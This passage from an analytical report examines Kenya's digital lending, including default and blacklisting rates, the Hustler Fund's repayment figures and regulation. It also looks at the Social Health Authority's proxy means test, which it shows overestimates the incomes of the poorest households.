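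### How many borrowers default

The best Kenyan figures come from Johnen, Parlasca and Mußhoff (2021). *Promises and pitfalls of digital credit* analyses 2,194 adults from a nationally representative household survey in late 2018 who had borrowed in the previous 12 months. "Semi-formal" lenders here are microfinance institutions, savings cooperatives and registered lending groups.

| Type of credit | Borrowers who defaulted | Defaults the lender reported | Borrowers blacklisted |
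|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 13.8% | 38.4% | 5.3% |
| Banks and government | 6.4% | 22.7% | 1.4% |
| Semi-formal | 7.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Digital loans accounted for 90 per cent of all blacklistings. The last column is the product of the other two, so the effects of default and reporting can be compared. If digital lenders had reported defaults only as often as banks did, they would have blacklisted about 3.1 per cent of their borrowers instead of 5.3 per cent. With the banks' default rate but their own reporting rate, they would have blacklisted 2.5 per cent. Both default and reporting seem to matter, but few people in the survey had defaulted on a bank loan, so the banks' reporting rate of 22.7 per cent has a standard error of nearly 12 points.

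Johnen and colleagues suggest that the mix of borrowers does not fully explain why digital borrowers default more often, though they make no causal claim. Digital borrowers earned about 17,000 shillings a month on average, against 31,000 for bank customers, and were four times as likely to live mainly from casual work. But borrowers from semi-formal lenders earned almost as little, at 18,000 shillings, and defaulted half as often. Members of a lending group know one another and have other reasons to repay, which survey questions on income would not measure.

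The survey relies on people admitting to default, so the true rates are probably higher, as lenders' own data also suggest. MicroSave analysed records from 14 providers and classed 16 per cent of digital loans as non-performing, meaning more than 90 days overdue, compared with 5 per cent of traditional loans. It counted 2.2 million people with such debts from 2016 to 2018. Johnen and colleagues cite an estimate that lenders had reported 2.7 million digital borrowers to the bureaus by 2017.

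MicroSave also found that 26.4 per cent of borrowers had taken two consecutive loans within 30 days, and called this a definite indicator of identity fraud. The Center for Financial Inclusion lists the same number among the warning signs of over-indebtedness. But the same pattern would appear without any fraud if borrowers took a second loan to pay off the first, or if shopkeepers borrowed every fortnight to restock.

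Izaguirre, Kaffenberger and Mazer (2018) analysed records of more than 20 million digital loans in Tanzania for CGAP, a financial-inclusion research group at the World Bank. Their *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa* reports that 17 per cent of the loans made over 23 months were in default, and that 85 per cent of the loans still open at the end of that period had gone unpaid for more than 90 days.

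The second number is high mostly because repaid loans leave the books and bad ones stay. A lender might make 100 one-month loans every month for 23 months, with 17 of each hundred never repaid. At the end it would have 340 bad loans from the first 20 months, 34 from the next two, and 100 new ones, so 72 per cent of its open loans would be long overdue. The 17 per cent is the more informative figure. CGAP also surveyed borrowers by phone, and 31 per cent of those in Tanzania said they had defaulted at some point, compared with 12 per cent in Kenya. Given the lending example, one would expect a higher rate per person than per loan.

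Being blacklisted is a real setback, but comparing default rates doesn't show whether borrowers would have been better off without the loan, so none of this quite amounts to measured harm. Many would otherwise have had no loan. The share of Kenyan adults who had ever borrowed from a bank, a semi-formal lender or a digital lender rose from 19.8 per cent in 2012 to 38.7 per cent in 2018, and 12.8 per cent of adults had borrowed only digitally.

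Supporters of digital credit also hoped that repaying a small loan on time would help borrowers get a bank loan later. The share of adults with bank credit barely changed over those years. Johnen and colleagues suspect that digital lenders report defaulters strictly but do not report good customers. A lender has spent money on an algorithm to find people who repay, and a public record of their repayments would let a rival poach them without that expense. If so, the bureaus' files are skewed before anyone trains a model on them, since a borrower who repays nine loans and misses the tenth may have a record of one default.

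This matters more where lenders rely on those files, like the large Nairobi bank that takes most of its score from the credit bureau. When an app reports a debt of a few dollars, another lender can then refuse the borrower because of it.

### Shaming and contact lists

App lenders usually required borrowers to hand over their contact list and transaction history. When a payment was late, some lenders called people on the list and asked them to tell the borrower to pay. MicroSave named Okash as an app that did this and Kopa Leo as one that shamed defaulters on their social media pages.

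*Terms and Conditions (Do Not) Apply* describes a retired office worker who got so tired of lenders' phone calls that he went back to borrowing from his *chama*, a local savings group. Younger people bought extra SIM cards and kept one line for money and another for everything else. Only two of the 17 interviewees knew how to look up the terms and conditions of an app they used, and those with basic phones had no way to open them.

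The researchers looked for people who had experienced or witnessed this kind of harm, so the interviews can't show how common it was. They do suggest that aggressive collection may degrade the data used to score borrowers for later loans, because when someone uses a second SIM card, each line holds only part of their record. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

### Studies that found benefits or no harm

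Evaluations with proper comparison groups show much more favourable results for digital credit than the default figures do. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021) compares people just above and just below M-Shwari's cut-off score for loans. The two groups are nearly the same, so a later difference between them can reasonably be attributed to loan access. About 34 per cent of those who qualified took a loan. Households with access were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without some expense, such as food or school fees, after a bad shock. The loans did not replace other borrowing. Summarising an earlier version of the study, Johnen and colleagues add that it found no transformative effects.

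*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial in Nigeria in which a digital lender approved some applicants at random, regardless of credit score. After about three months, the approved applicants reported clearly higher well-being. The trial found no significant effect on other measures of welfare, and was precise enough to rule out large increases or decreases in income or spending.

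*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2021) compared people on either side of a score cut-off for digital loans in Malawi. Borrowers understood the fees poorly and often paid late, but access to the loans did not appear to leave people worse off.

These results are compatible with the Kenyan blacklisting figures, because a few borrowers can lose heavily without making the average negative. If 95 of 100 borrowers each gain the equivalent of 100 shillings from having cash in an emergency, and the other five are blacklisted at a cost of 1,500 shillings each, the net gain is 2,000 shillings, or 20 per person. A trial would show a small average benefit or none, even though five people were much worse off.

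Three months is also too short to learn what a bad credit record does to someone who needs a larger loan two years later, although it is long enough for borrowers to feel relief at getting a loan. The cut-off studies have a different weakness because they cover people near the cut-off. They provide little evidence about applicants with very low scores, whom the lender turned away, or about long-standing customers with high limits. Still, three separate evaluations did not find that these loans ruin the typical borrower, and anyone who believes they do has to explain why.

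### Scoring, price, speed and collection

No study has separated the effect of the scoring from everything else about these loans, but the evidence allows a rough division.

The score decides who gets a loan and how large it is. It can be blamed for approving people who could not afford to repay, and for counting a client who pays on time but goes hungry as a good outcome. A more accurate model would help with the first problem, but not the second unless the lender also changed the model's target. The Center for Financial Inclusion urges lenders to build clients' debt stress into the model. It thinks they could probably use data they already collect to identify clients who are accumulating loans from several lenders, and to find other proxies for debt stress.

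The higher the fee, the more defaults a lender can absorb. With equal loans and a 9 per cent fee, it breaks even when about 8.3 per cent of borrowers default. With a 1 per cent fee, it breaks even at just under 1 per cent, so the same lender using the same model would have to refuse far more people. A high fee therefore makes loose approval profitable. It also lets risky borrowers get loans they would otherwise be refused, so a cap on charges would probably shut some of them out.

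Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2021), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, compared similar borrowers in Mexico who happened to wait different lengths of time for their money. Doubling the wait from ten hours to twenty reduced the likelihood of default by 21 per cent. The credit score was the same in both cases. The study covers only one lender, where almost 27 per cent of borrowers defaulted, but it suggests that instant delivery, which lenders advertise as the main attraction, causes some of the defaults.

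Blacklisting and shaming happen after a credit model has approved the loan. A person decides, or writes a rule, to report a debt of 300 shillings to a credit bureau or to call the borrower's mother-in-law. Semi-formal lenders, whose borrowers had similar means, reported about 2 per cent of their defaults. These practices are the easiest part of the problem to fix, and Kenya's regulators began with them.

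### From delisting to licensing

Kenya's parliament first tried to limit the cost of borrowing with a 2016 law that capped interest rates, but mobile lenders avoided the cap by arguing that they charged "facilitation fees" rather than interest.

In April 2020, Kenya's central bank barred unregulated digital lenders from reporting to the credit bureaus and ended the blacklisting of debts below 1,000 shillings. People already listed for less than that were to be removed. By MicroSave's earlier count, a threshold of about $10 would have covered nearly half of those with overdue digital loans. Such delistings leave other lenders knowing less about who is already in trouble, though a lender that treats any default as disqualifying makes poor use of that information anyway. In November 2022, the central bank announced that participating banks would write off half of each overdue short-term mobile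 loan and restore the credit standing of borrowers who agreed to repay the rest. It said that more than four million listed people stood to benefit.

Kenya's Parliament amended the Central Bank of Kenya Act in 2021 to bring in licensing for digital lenders, and regulations followed in March 2022. The regulations forbid lenders from using a customer's contact list to chase late payments. According to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), the aim was to address high loan costs, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information.

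Kenya's Parliament widened the law in 2024 to cover all "non-deposit-taking credit providers", digital or otherwise. The central bank circulated draft regulations in August 2025, issued the impact statement in May 2026 and has since published the final version. On 3 October 2026, Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* described the rules as newly published. They replace the 2022 rules, and Afriwise's *The Draft Central Bank of Kenya (Non-Deposit Taking Credit Providers) Regulations, 2025* explains that lenders licensed under the old rules keep their licences.

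The regulations require a complaints mechanism for customers, set contents for loan agreements, and a code of conduct that the central bank can enforce. Under the 2024 law, a lender can lose its licence for leaving complaints unresolved or, as Spencer West's *A Refresher on the Licensing and Ongoing Compliance Requirements* notes, for charges it cannot justify. The regulations also cover the exchange of credit information and non-performing loans. This gives a feedback channel to a borrower who finds a wrong entry in her credit record, but it helps much less when a borrower is wrongly refused a loan, because she has no entry to dispute.

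The impact statement does not mention scoring models, algorithms or automated decisions. It lists credit appraisal and risk management among the subjects of the regulations, and an inspector could use those headings to ask how a score works. But it gives no sign of a duty to test models for errors or to find out what happens to refused applicants. The closest provision in Kenyan law is in the Data Protection Act of 2019, which lets a person ask for a fully automated decision to be reconsidered, but applicants must first suspect that the decision was wrong.

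The statement is weak as an impact assessment. It does not estimate how many borrowers the rules would protect or how many might lose access to credit. According to the statement, the regulations will affect only banks that break the Banking Act and "will not impact the Public", but the regulations concern lenders that are not banks. The passage reads as if it was copied from a statement about banking penalties.

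The exemption for banks may matter more. The Central Bank of Kenya's draft (2025) excludes any institution licensed under the Banking Act, so it would not cover M-Shwari, which is a bank's product, or other bank loans sold through phones. In 2018 banks and phone companies supplied 97 per cent of Kenya's digital credit. Banks have their own rules, but the protections Parliament wrote in response to the app lenders do not automatically cover borrowers who use the largest product.

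The licensed sector has grown quickly since then. The central bank had licensed 281 digital lenders by October 2026 (Capital FM, *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281*, 2026). Outstanding digital loans reached 153.8 billion shillings in June, double the amount a year earlier (The Rio Times, *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year*, 2026). In an opinion piece for allAfrica, *AI Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026), Kevin Mutiso counts 8.37 million loans from licensed lenders, worth more than 150 billion shillings, and says that models, not credit officers, assess the applications. The average loan is therefore about 18,000 shillings, far more than the debts that put many borrowers on the 2018 blacklists.

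Two recent measures would limit what a defaulter owes. Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans* reports that the new regulations put repayments towards the principal first, then fees, then interest. This slows the growth of the debt when interest is charged on the unpaid principal. A bill before Parliament would cap the interest a lender can recover on a non-performing loan at the principal still unpaid when the loan went bad, according to allAfrica's *Bill Seeks to Cap Interest Charged By Mobile Lenders* (2026). Someone who borrowed 1,000 shillings and repaid nothing would owe at most 2,000, plus the costs of recovery.

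The cap would stop the worst debt spirals, but it would hardly have helped the borrowers who owed almost twice their original loan, since their debts were still under the limit. Its effect also depends on which charges it covers. The committee chairman behind the bill says it covers interest, fees and penalties together, but the summary of the bill's provisions mentions only interest. The difference matters because mobile lenders got around the 2016 law by calling their interest a fee.

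## The Hustler Fund, Kenya's state lending scheme

While Kenya's regulators were restraining the app lenders, the government became a digital lender itself. On 30 November 2022 President William Ruto launched the Financial Inclusion Fund, better known as the Hustler Fund, after his campaign's word for low earners and small traders. *Failing the Hustlers* (2025), a critical report by the non-governmental Kenya Human Rights Commission, describes the terms. A first-time borrower could typically get 500 shillings (about $4) for 14 days at 8 per cent a year. Applicants had to be adult citizens with an identity card, a mobile-money account and a SIM card in use for more than 30 days. The fund kept back 5 per cent of the loan as savings, mostly for a pension, so someone who borrowed 500 shillings received 475. In under three weeks 16.6 million customers signed up, and the fund lent 9.6 billion shillings.

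The loans were very cheap. Interest on 500 shillings for 14 days comes to 1.53 shillings, while a 7.5 per cent charge like M-Shwari's would be 37.50. At the fund's rate, a lender loses money if more than about 0.3 per cent of what it lends goes unpaid, even before running costs. If 10 per cent of first loans failed, the fund would need 37 rounds of lending, or nearly a year and a half, to recover the loss. The Treasury would therefore bear the loss from almost any default.

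### What the score left out

An engineering manager at a large phone company, one of the insiders in the Nairobi ethnography, told Mwesigwa and colleagues that existing credit scores excluded most of the population and qualified some people for only 100 shillings. The fund's partners, which were banks and phone companies, were supposed to fix this. He says they disregarded betting and account turnover, two of the main inputs in commercial scoring. The fund also didn't report defaulters to the credit bureaus, a policy he says the president announced himself. The fund has not published its formula, so this account relies mainly on what he said.

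A lender that ignores betting accepts many young people it would otherwise refuse, because betting is so common among them. But those who bet the most are more likely to default. If 300 of 1,000 applicants bet heavily, and half of them would default compared with 20 per cent of the other 700, ignoring betting raises the lender's default rate from 20 to 29 per cent. It also brings in 150 heavy bettors who repay, which may justify the extra defaults in a scheme meant to include people.

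Scoring borrowers on account turnover penalizes a hawker who has little money passing through her phone, even if she is careful with it. But leaving turnover out of the score removes a rough measure of what a borrower can afford to repay. The omission probably did little damage on loans of 500 shillings, since Moonshot's first score relied on cash flow and failed badly. It would matter more for loans near the fund's limit of 50,000 shillings.

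The third choice protected people from losing access to all formal credit over a few hundred shillings. Susan Auma Mang'eni, the top civil servant in the small-business ministry, says a bad listing stays on record for seven years. But without listings, borrowers who didn't want another loan from the fund had little reason to repay the first, and other lenders couldn't see who had defaulted.

### Default rates from 14 to 87 per cent

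The published default figures vary so much mainly because they have different denominators. The best known is 68.3 per cent, from the KHRC report of August 2025. Mwesigwa and colleagues repeat it as the fund's rate of non-performing loans, but the report dates it to December 2022, and none of the fund's loans could have been 90 days overdue before mid-March 2023. The figure probably comes from the 32 per cent repayment rate, the lowest KHRC gives for 14 to 20 December 2022. That was the first week any loan fell due.

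The 64 per cent figure comes from the Auditor-General's audit for 2023/24, quoted in Kenyans.co.ke's *Auditor General exposes how underage Kenyans received Ksh31M Hustler Fund*. On 30 June 2024, 8.7 billion shillings, or 64 per cent of what borrowers owed, had been outstanding for more than a year. Like CGAP's 85 per cent for Tanzania, this mostly shows how old the remaining debts are. It is better to compare the 8.7 billion with the 32.0 billion shillings that the fund had lent by the end of June 2023, since all the year-old debts came from that lending. About 27 per cent of the first seven months' lending was still unpaid a year later.

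The Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Financial Inclusion Fund (Hustler Fund)* (2026), which covers the year to June 2025, put the share at 87 per cent a year later. This is probably too high. The auditor counts 13.2 billion shillings as more than a year old, which equals the entire restated balance of the previous June. The calculation therefore assumes that nobody paid off any of that balance in 12 months.

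The lowest figure is the most recent. Beja (2026), in *State introduces incentive to boost Hustler Fund repayment amid growing defaults*, reported on 1 August that borrowers had defaulted on about 12.5 billion of 90 billion shillings. The article gives the rate as 15 to 20 per cent, but 12.5 billion is about 14 per cent of 90 billion. Gakii (2026), in *Borrowers can now repay Hustler Fund loans using bonga points*, dates the 12.5 billion to March and puts the rate at 15 per cent, which implies total lending of about 83 billion at that time. A minister gave the 90 billion figure in late July, as reported in Capital FM's *Hustler Fund disbursements hit Sh90bn as repeat borrowing, savings rise* (2026).

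Measuring defaults against total lending also makes the fund's record look better, because repeat loans to good payers keep increasing the total even if no earlier defaulter pays. The 12.5 billion figure is uncertain, because the accounts for June 2025 show a higher unpaid principal of 13.6 billion. It is unclear whether the difference reflects late repayments or debts the fund stopped counting. The Auditor-General has told MPs that nothing supports writing off 6 billion shillings of loans, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *No evidence to support Sh6 billion Hustler Fund write-off*.

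Comparing the amount lent with the amount repaid in each period avoids some of these problems. The first row below comes from the 2022/23 audit, as KHRC reports it, and the other two come from the fund's latest accounts.

| Period | Lent (billion shillings) | Repaid (billion shillings) | Gap as a share of lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to June 2023 | 32.0 | 21.5 | 33% |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 8% |
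| July 2024 to June 2025 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 8% |

The gap only approximates a default rate, because repayments include late payments on old loans and some of the newest loans were not yet due. Still, it shows that most of the unpaid money dates from the first seven months.

The default rate looks much higher when measured by number of borrowers than by value. In June 2023, 14.2 million loans were more than 90 days overdue, with an average of 579 shillings outstanding on each. The fund had about 21 million borrowers around then, so if each overdue loan belonged to a different person, about two-thirds of borrowers had defaulted. That would fit the engineering manager's claim that repayment was "well below 40%", compared with about 60 per cent for mobile loans in general. It also happens to be close to KHRC's 68.3 per cent. But the estimate is rough, because so many documents were missing that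 the auditor declined to give an opinion on that year's accounts.

### Why borrowers didn't repay

Poor scoring can explain only part of this, because the fund did hardly any credit scoring when it made its first loans. The government began assigning credit scores on 28 February 2023, three months after the launch, according to Mwanaspoti's *KCB taps Hustler Fund data to offer Sh1.5bn daily mobile-based loans*. KCB, a large commercial bank, built the model, which sorts borrowers into nine ratings from A1 down to C3. Some rule set loan limits before then, since one student told an interviewer of being offered 1,500 shillings, but there was no record yet of how people repaid the fund.

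Repayment improved after scoring began, but scoring may not be the cause. The fund freezes the account of anyone 30 days late. Once millions of non-payers have dropped out, the remaining borrowers will repay at a higher rate under almost any scoring model.

The auditor also found weak controls. In 2024/25 the fund lent 60 million shillings to customers with no loan limit, 25 million to people who already had an unpaid loan, and 116 million to people with no identity number on file. Together these loans made up about 1 per cent of the year's lending, too little to explain the losses.

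KHRC puts more weight on politics, arguing that many people saw the loans as a reward for electing Ruto. It quotes a borrower of 500 shillings who said "I used it for alcohol, and I will not repay." The engineering manager also says the companies involved treated the fund as a political promise rather than a business. The quotations come from television and online interviews, and nobody has counted how many borrowers felt this way. Borrowers do sometimes repay the state. Kenya's Women Enterprise Fund, which lends through groups, had a repayment rate of 92 per cent over five years, although the rate for the government's Uwezo Fund, which also lends to groups, was only about 41 per cent.

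The lack of a penalty is a more convincing explanation. However, savings groups and similar lenders also rarely report defaulters, and their borrowers default less often than digital borrowers, perhaps because members know one another. The Hustler Fund neither reported defaulters nor had such personal ties to enforce its loans, and KHRC points out that a borrower could get around a frozen account by switching phone companies.

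Many borrowers complained that the loans were too small. A shop owner said hers was not enough to buy stock, though a vegetable seller made a profit of 500 shillings by buying an extra 500 shillings' worth of pawpaw. Small loans should be easier to repay, but their size probably left borrowers with little to lose by defaulting, since access to another 475 shillings is worth little to someone who can't use it in a business.

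Moonshot's experience is the best reason to doubt that politics was the main cause of the fund's low repayment. Moonshot also started with loans of 500 shillings, and its repayment rate was even lower, at about 20 per cent, though it had no link to a president's name. Tiny loans to strangers may be poorly repaid whoever makes them. The political branding probably made repayment worse, but the fund introduced the branding, the small loans and the promise not to list defaulters all at once, so their effects can't be separated. The fund could have learned more by randomly varying the size of the first loan or the wording of its reminders.

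### The government's defence

Mang'eni defended the fund in an online broadcast in 2025, days after KHRC called for its abolition. She described it as a policy to correct a failure in the credit market, and said some digital lenders charge up to 10 per cent a day. She argued that 500 shillings is a normal first loan limit in an economy of very small purchases, and preferred to talk about the 5 million of the fund's 26 million borrowers who were repaying "really well".

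The price is the strongest part of this defence. Borrowing 500 shillings for a full year costs about 40 shillings in interest from the fund, compared with 450 at M-Shwari's monthly rate. Ruto also says the fund has helped about 2 million people get off the credit blacklist, and that nearly a million now qualify for loans of up to 150,000 shillings (Kamau 2026, *Ruto*). It is hard to tell how many people came off the blacklist because of the fund, since the central bank's 2022 write-off deal also restored people's credit standing.

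Neither KHRC nor the fund has measured whether the loans made borrowers better off. KHRC concludes that the loans did nothing for businesses or jobs, but it relied on interviews and existing statistics. The fund's representatives point to success stories.

The main change since the launch is the Bridge Loan, which the fund introduced in December 2024 for people with good repayment records. By June 2025 it had lent 5.3 billion shillings in Bridge Loans, averaging about 3,900 each, and borrowers had repaid 4.3 billion. The chairman takes this as proof that the rating model works. The unpaid 1.0 billion is 19 per cent of the money lent and about two-thirds of the year's growth in unpaid principal. Some of it was probably not yet due, but the accounts don't separate late loans from current ones. A person who reliably repays 500 shillings may be a worse risk at 4,000. The Office of the Auditor-General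 found no evidence that anyone had formally approved the product. It also found no fund-wide credit policy or strategy for collecting bad loans.

Other changes reward repayment or make it easier. Borrowers with good repayment records can now get business training, and since July 2026 borrowers have been able to repay with Safaricom loyalty points. They repaid 3 million shillings this way in the first week, about 0.02 per cent of the amount in default.

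### Who paid for the repayment data

Mang'eni also says the fund now has the country's largest database on borrowers. This suggests that lending to nearly everyone can also be defended as a way to address the selective labels problem, because it reveals the behaviour of people other lenders would have refused. Dropping betting and turnover from the approval rule could even help, because a lender can still compare heavy bettors' repayments with their betting records afterwards. The fund also reached people the loan apps could not, since 51 per cent of its early borrowers used basic phones.

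But the fund was a very wasteful way to buy data. Estimating a group's default rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 randomly chosen loans. Doing this for 100 groups would take a million loans. At 500 shillings each, they would cost 500 million shillings even if nobody repaid. By contrast, the fund had 10.5 billion shillings in unpaid principal after seven months.

The data may also mislead a commercial lender. Someone who didn't repay a government loan with no penalty for default might well repay a bank that reports defaults, so the chance of repayment given the same phone record could be quite different. The fund's service providers handle the lending and repayments and keep the records, and the auditor found that the fund has no independent system to verify them.

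KCB has nonetheless found the data useful. Its finance director, Lawrence Kimathi, told Mwanaspoti that the bank's mobile lending grew by 30 per cent in 2025 to 544 billion shillings, or 1.5 billion a day. He credited the fund's data and a stable system that pays out within seconds. The fund itself lends about 50 million a day. Kimathi's figures don't show how much of the growth came from the data. Digital lending was growing quickly across Kenya, and a bank with fast, reliable loans might have grown anyway.

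The public paid for most of this knowledge. By June 2025 the Treasury had put 14.4 billion shillings into the fund for lending, and borrowers owed 13.6 billion in principal. If they repaid none of the principal and interest they owed, the fund's net assets would fall from 15.3 billion to less than 0.1 billion. The fund still reported a surplus for the year because its accounts count interest owed as income and include no expense for bad loans. The Treasury cut the fund's annual allocation from 10 billion shillings in 2023/24 to 300 million in 2025/26, according to Citizen Digital's *KHRC wants 'failed' Hustler Fund scrapped, warns of attempts to reform it*.

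KCB does not appear to have paid for the data, since the fund's only income in 2024/25 was loan interest and a 10 million shilling transfer from the ministry. KCB did give something in return by building the platform and the score. Customers who got a KCB loan because of their record with the fund may also have gained, but rival banks could not use the same records to offer them a better price.

A July 2026 government plan could spread the benefit by getting commercial banks to make larger loans, without collateral, to people who have repaid the fund reliably (Kamau, 2026, *Good Hustler Fund Repayers Set for Major Credit Boost Under New Plan*). This would give good payers the public record that private digital lenders seem reluctant to share. It could also undo the promise not to list defaulters, because once banks expect a good borrower to have a good record with the fund, they may treat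 the lack of one as a bad sign, even for people who never borrowed from it.

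## Kenya's formula for charging informal workers for health insurance

The Hustler Fund lent to informal workers without knowing what they earned. Kenya's new health insurer must charge the same people a share of their income, so it has to estimate what each household earns.

The Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund (NHIF) in October 2024. Informal workers could join the old fund voluntarily for a flat 500 shillings a month. Now every Kenyan has to register. Employers deduct 2.75 per cent of gross pay from salaried workers, and households without a salary owe 2.75 per cent of what SHA estimates their income to be, as a guide on allAfrica explains. Both groups pay at least 300 shillings a month.

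SHA makes these estimates with a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's income or consumption from visible items such as its roof, toilet or radio. Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped formalize the method in the mid-1990s. Governments have mostly used it to decide who is poor enough for cash transfers or food subsidies. Kenya uses it to set a bill for almost every household outside payroll work, so any error changes what a family pays.

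### From a roof and a radio to a premium

To build a proxy means test, statisticians start with a survey that records both what households own and what they consume. They use consumption because people report spending more reliably than earnings. They then build a formula from the facts that go with high or low consumption, and apply it to households outside the survey.

SHA's formula uses 43 variables and comes from the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, which covered about 17,000 households. It is a linear regression:

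log c = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Here c is monthly consumption per person, each x is an answer (1 for owning a radio, 0 for not owning one), and each b is a weight. There are two sets of weights, one for towns and one for the countryside. The logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit. The bill then depends on the estimate for the whole household:

premium = 2.75% of estimated household income, or 300 shillings if that is more

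Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) gives the illustrative example of a couple with two children who grow maize in Murang'a County. Owning their home adds 3,287 shillings to the formula's estimate of their monthly income, a phone adds 2,970 and a radio 1,234. An iron roof subtracts 1,710, and a concrete floor subtracts another 2,338, possibly because the formula compares it with tiles. The formula estimates their income at 18,500 shillings when it is actually 11,000, so their premium is 509 shillings instead of 303.

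### Why the formula overestimates the poorest

This kind of error would occur even with perfect survey data. Suppose two rural families give identical answers, but one consumes 3,000 shillings per person and the other 6,000. The formula has to give both the same estimate, and the estimate that minimizes its errors lies between those amounts, too high for the poorer family and too low for the richer one.

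The size of the effect follows from how least-squares regression works. Write y for a household's true log consumption, ȳ for the average and ŷ for the formula's prediction. Least squares picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible, which leaves the errors uncorrelated with the predictions. (If they were correlated, rescaling the predictions would shrink the errors further.) It follows that

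Cov(ŷ, y) = Var(ŷ)

R² is the share of the variation in y that the formula explains, or Var(ŷ)/Var(y). The slope of the line that relates predictions to true values is therefore

Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²

So predictions move, on average, only R² as far from the mean as true values do:

average ŷ = ȳ + R²(y − ȳ)

average error = (1 − R²)(ȳ − y)

The error is positive for everyone below the mean and grows with the distance from it. (The straight line is exact if consumption and predictions follow a joint normal distribution, and otherwise it is the best linear approximation.)

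Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that rebuilt the formula, found an R² of 0.46 for rural households and 0.66 for urban ones. To turn these into percentages, assume that log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6. A rural household one standard deviation below the mean then has an average log error of 0.54 × 0.6 = 0.324, and e^0.324 = 1.38, so the formula typically overestimates its consumption by 38 per cent. The other cases work the same way:

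| True consumption | Rural estimate | Urban estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 91% too high | 50% too high |
| One below | 38% too high | 23% too high |
| One above | 28% too low | 18% too low |
| Two above | 48% too low | 34% too low |

A household two standard deviations below the mean lives on about 30 per cent of the typical amount, but the rural formula estimates that it lives on nearly twice as much as it does.

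The formula is unbiased in one sense, because its errors in log consumption average out to zero among households with the same estimate. But they don't average out among households with the same true income, which is the comparison that matters to a family paying the bill.

SHA could remove the average bias by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by R², but this would also enlarge the random part of the error. For the rural formula, the variance of the errors would rise from 0.54 to 1.17 times the variance of log consumption. Poor households would no longer face a systematic overestimate, but many more families would get bills that were far too high or far too low. Only more informative questions would reduce both problems.

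### The reporters' reconstruction

The government published its formula in March 2024 without saying which facts about a household it used. In August 2025 reporters from Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian began seeking the details. SHA ignored their request until Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to respond. That November SHA disclosed the survey, the variables and the form of the regression, but not the weights.

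The reporters estimated the weights themselves, using a survey they obtained from the national statistics bureau. They split the survey into rural and urban households, fitted a regression to 80 per cent of each group and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), published with the investigation in May.

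In this test, the formula overestimated the consumption of 80 per cent of the poorest households and got 16 per cent right. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60 per cent of the wealthiest. The derivation predicts a figure close to the reporters' 80 per cent, so no bug or hidden adjustment is needed to explain it. If the distributions are normal, the formula should overestimate the consumption of 86 per cent of rural households that are one standard deviation below the mean, and 76 per cent of urban ones, whatever the standard deviation is.

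They also measured the exclusion error, which is the share of poor households that the formula classes as not poor:

exclusion error = poor households classed as not poor / all poor households

The formula's exclusion error was 39 per cent for the poorest 40 per cent of households (roughly the share below the national poverty line) and more than half for the poorest quarter. These rates are bad but not unusual for the method. A report for the Australian aid agency, which Lighthouse Reports cites, found exclusion errors of 44 to 71 per cent in four countries.

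*Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025) gave a more favourable estimate. The paper designed a means test for the health ministry to use, and David Khaoya had helped to develop SHA's. Its abstract reported an exclusion error of 25.9 per cent for the poorest 40 per cent, and only 2.7 per cent for the poorest quarter. The much smaller error for the poorest quarter is strange because that group is harder to identify, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing. The authors had the paper withdrawn in May 2026, so it is weak evidence against the reporters' figure.

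The reporters found that poor households were more likely to get too high an estimate if they had electricity, had a head who had finished secondary school, were made up mostly of women or were in richer counties. These traits usually go with higher consumption, but a household can have them and still be poor. If a tailor loses her customers, for example, the formula still counts her schooling and electricity connection towards a higher estimate.

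The main limit of the reconstruction is that SHA's real weights may differ, and SHA may clean or adjust the results in undisclosed ways. The reporters also tested the formula on answers given to survey staff, whereas people who register with SHA answer for themselves. Some may not report owning a radio, which would lower their bills. SHA says it tries to fill in values from government databases to prevent this.

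### When an overestimate changes the bill

The premium is 2.75 per cent of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month, so a household earning less than 10,909 shillings a month owes the minimum. Overestimating its income raises its premium only if the estimate exceeds 10,909 shillings.

Take two rural households that live on 2,000 shillings per person, and suppose the formula overestimates both by 91 per cent:

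| | Two people | Six people |
|---|---|---|
| True income | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Correct premium | 300 | 330 |
| Estimated income | 7,640 | 22,920 |
| Premium charged | 300 | 630 |

The larger family pays almost twice what it should. The couple pays the correct amount, but the minimum charge that Parliament set makes that 7.5 per cent of its income.

One of the reporters' cases from the survey is an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a, who skip meals and live far below the poverty line. The reporters say the formula would charge the couple more than 2.5 times what they should pay, partly because of a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational school. The rural poverty line is 3,947 shillings a month per adult, so the couple should pay the minimum premium. The formula would have to estimate their income at over 27,000 shillings to bill them 2.5 times that amount. The reporters' figure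 is probably a ratio of incomes rather than bills.

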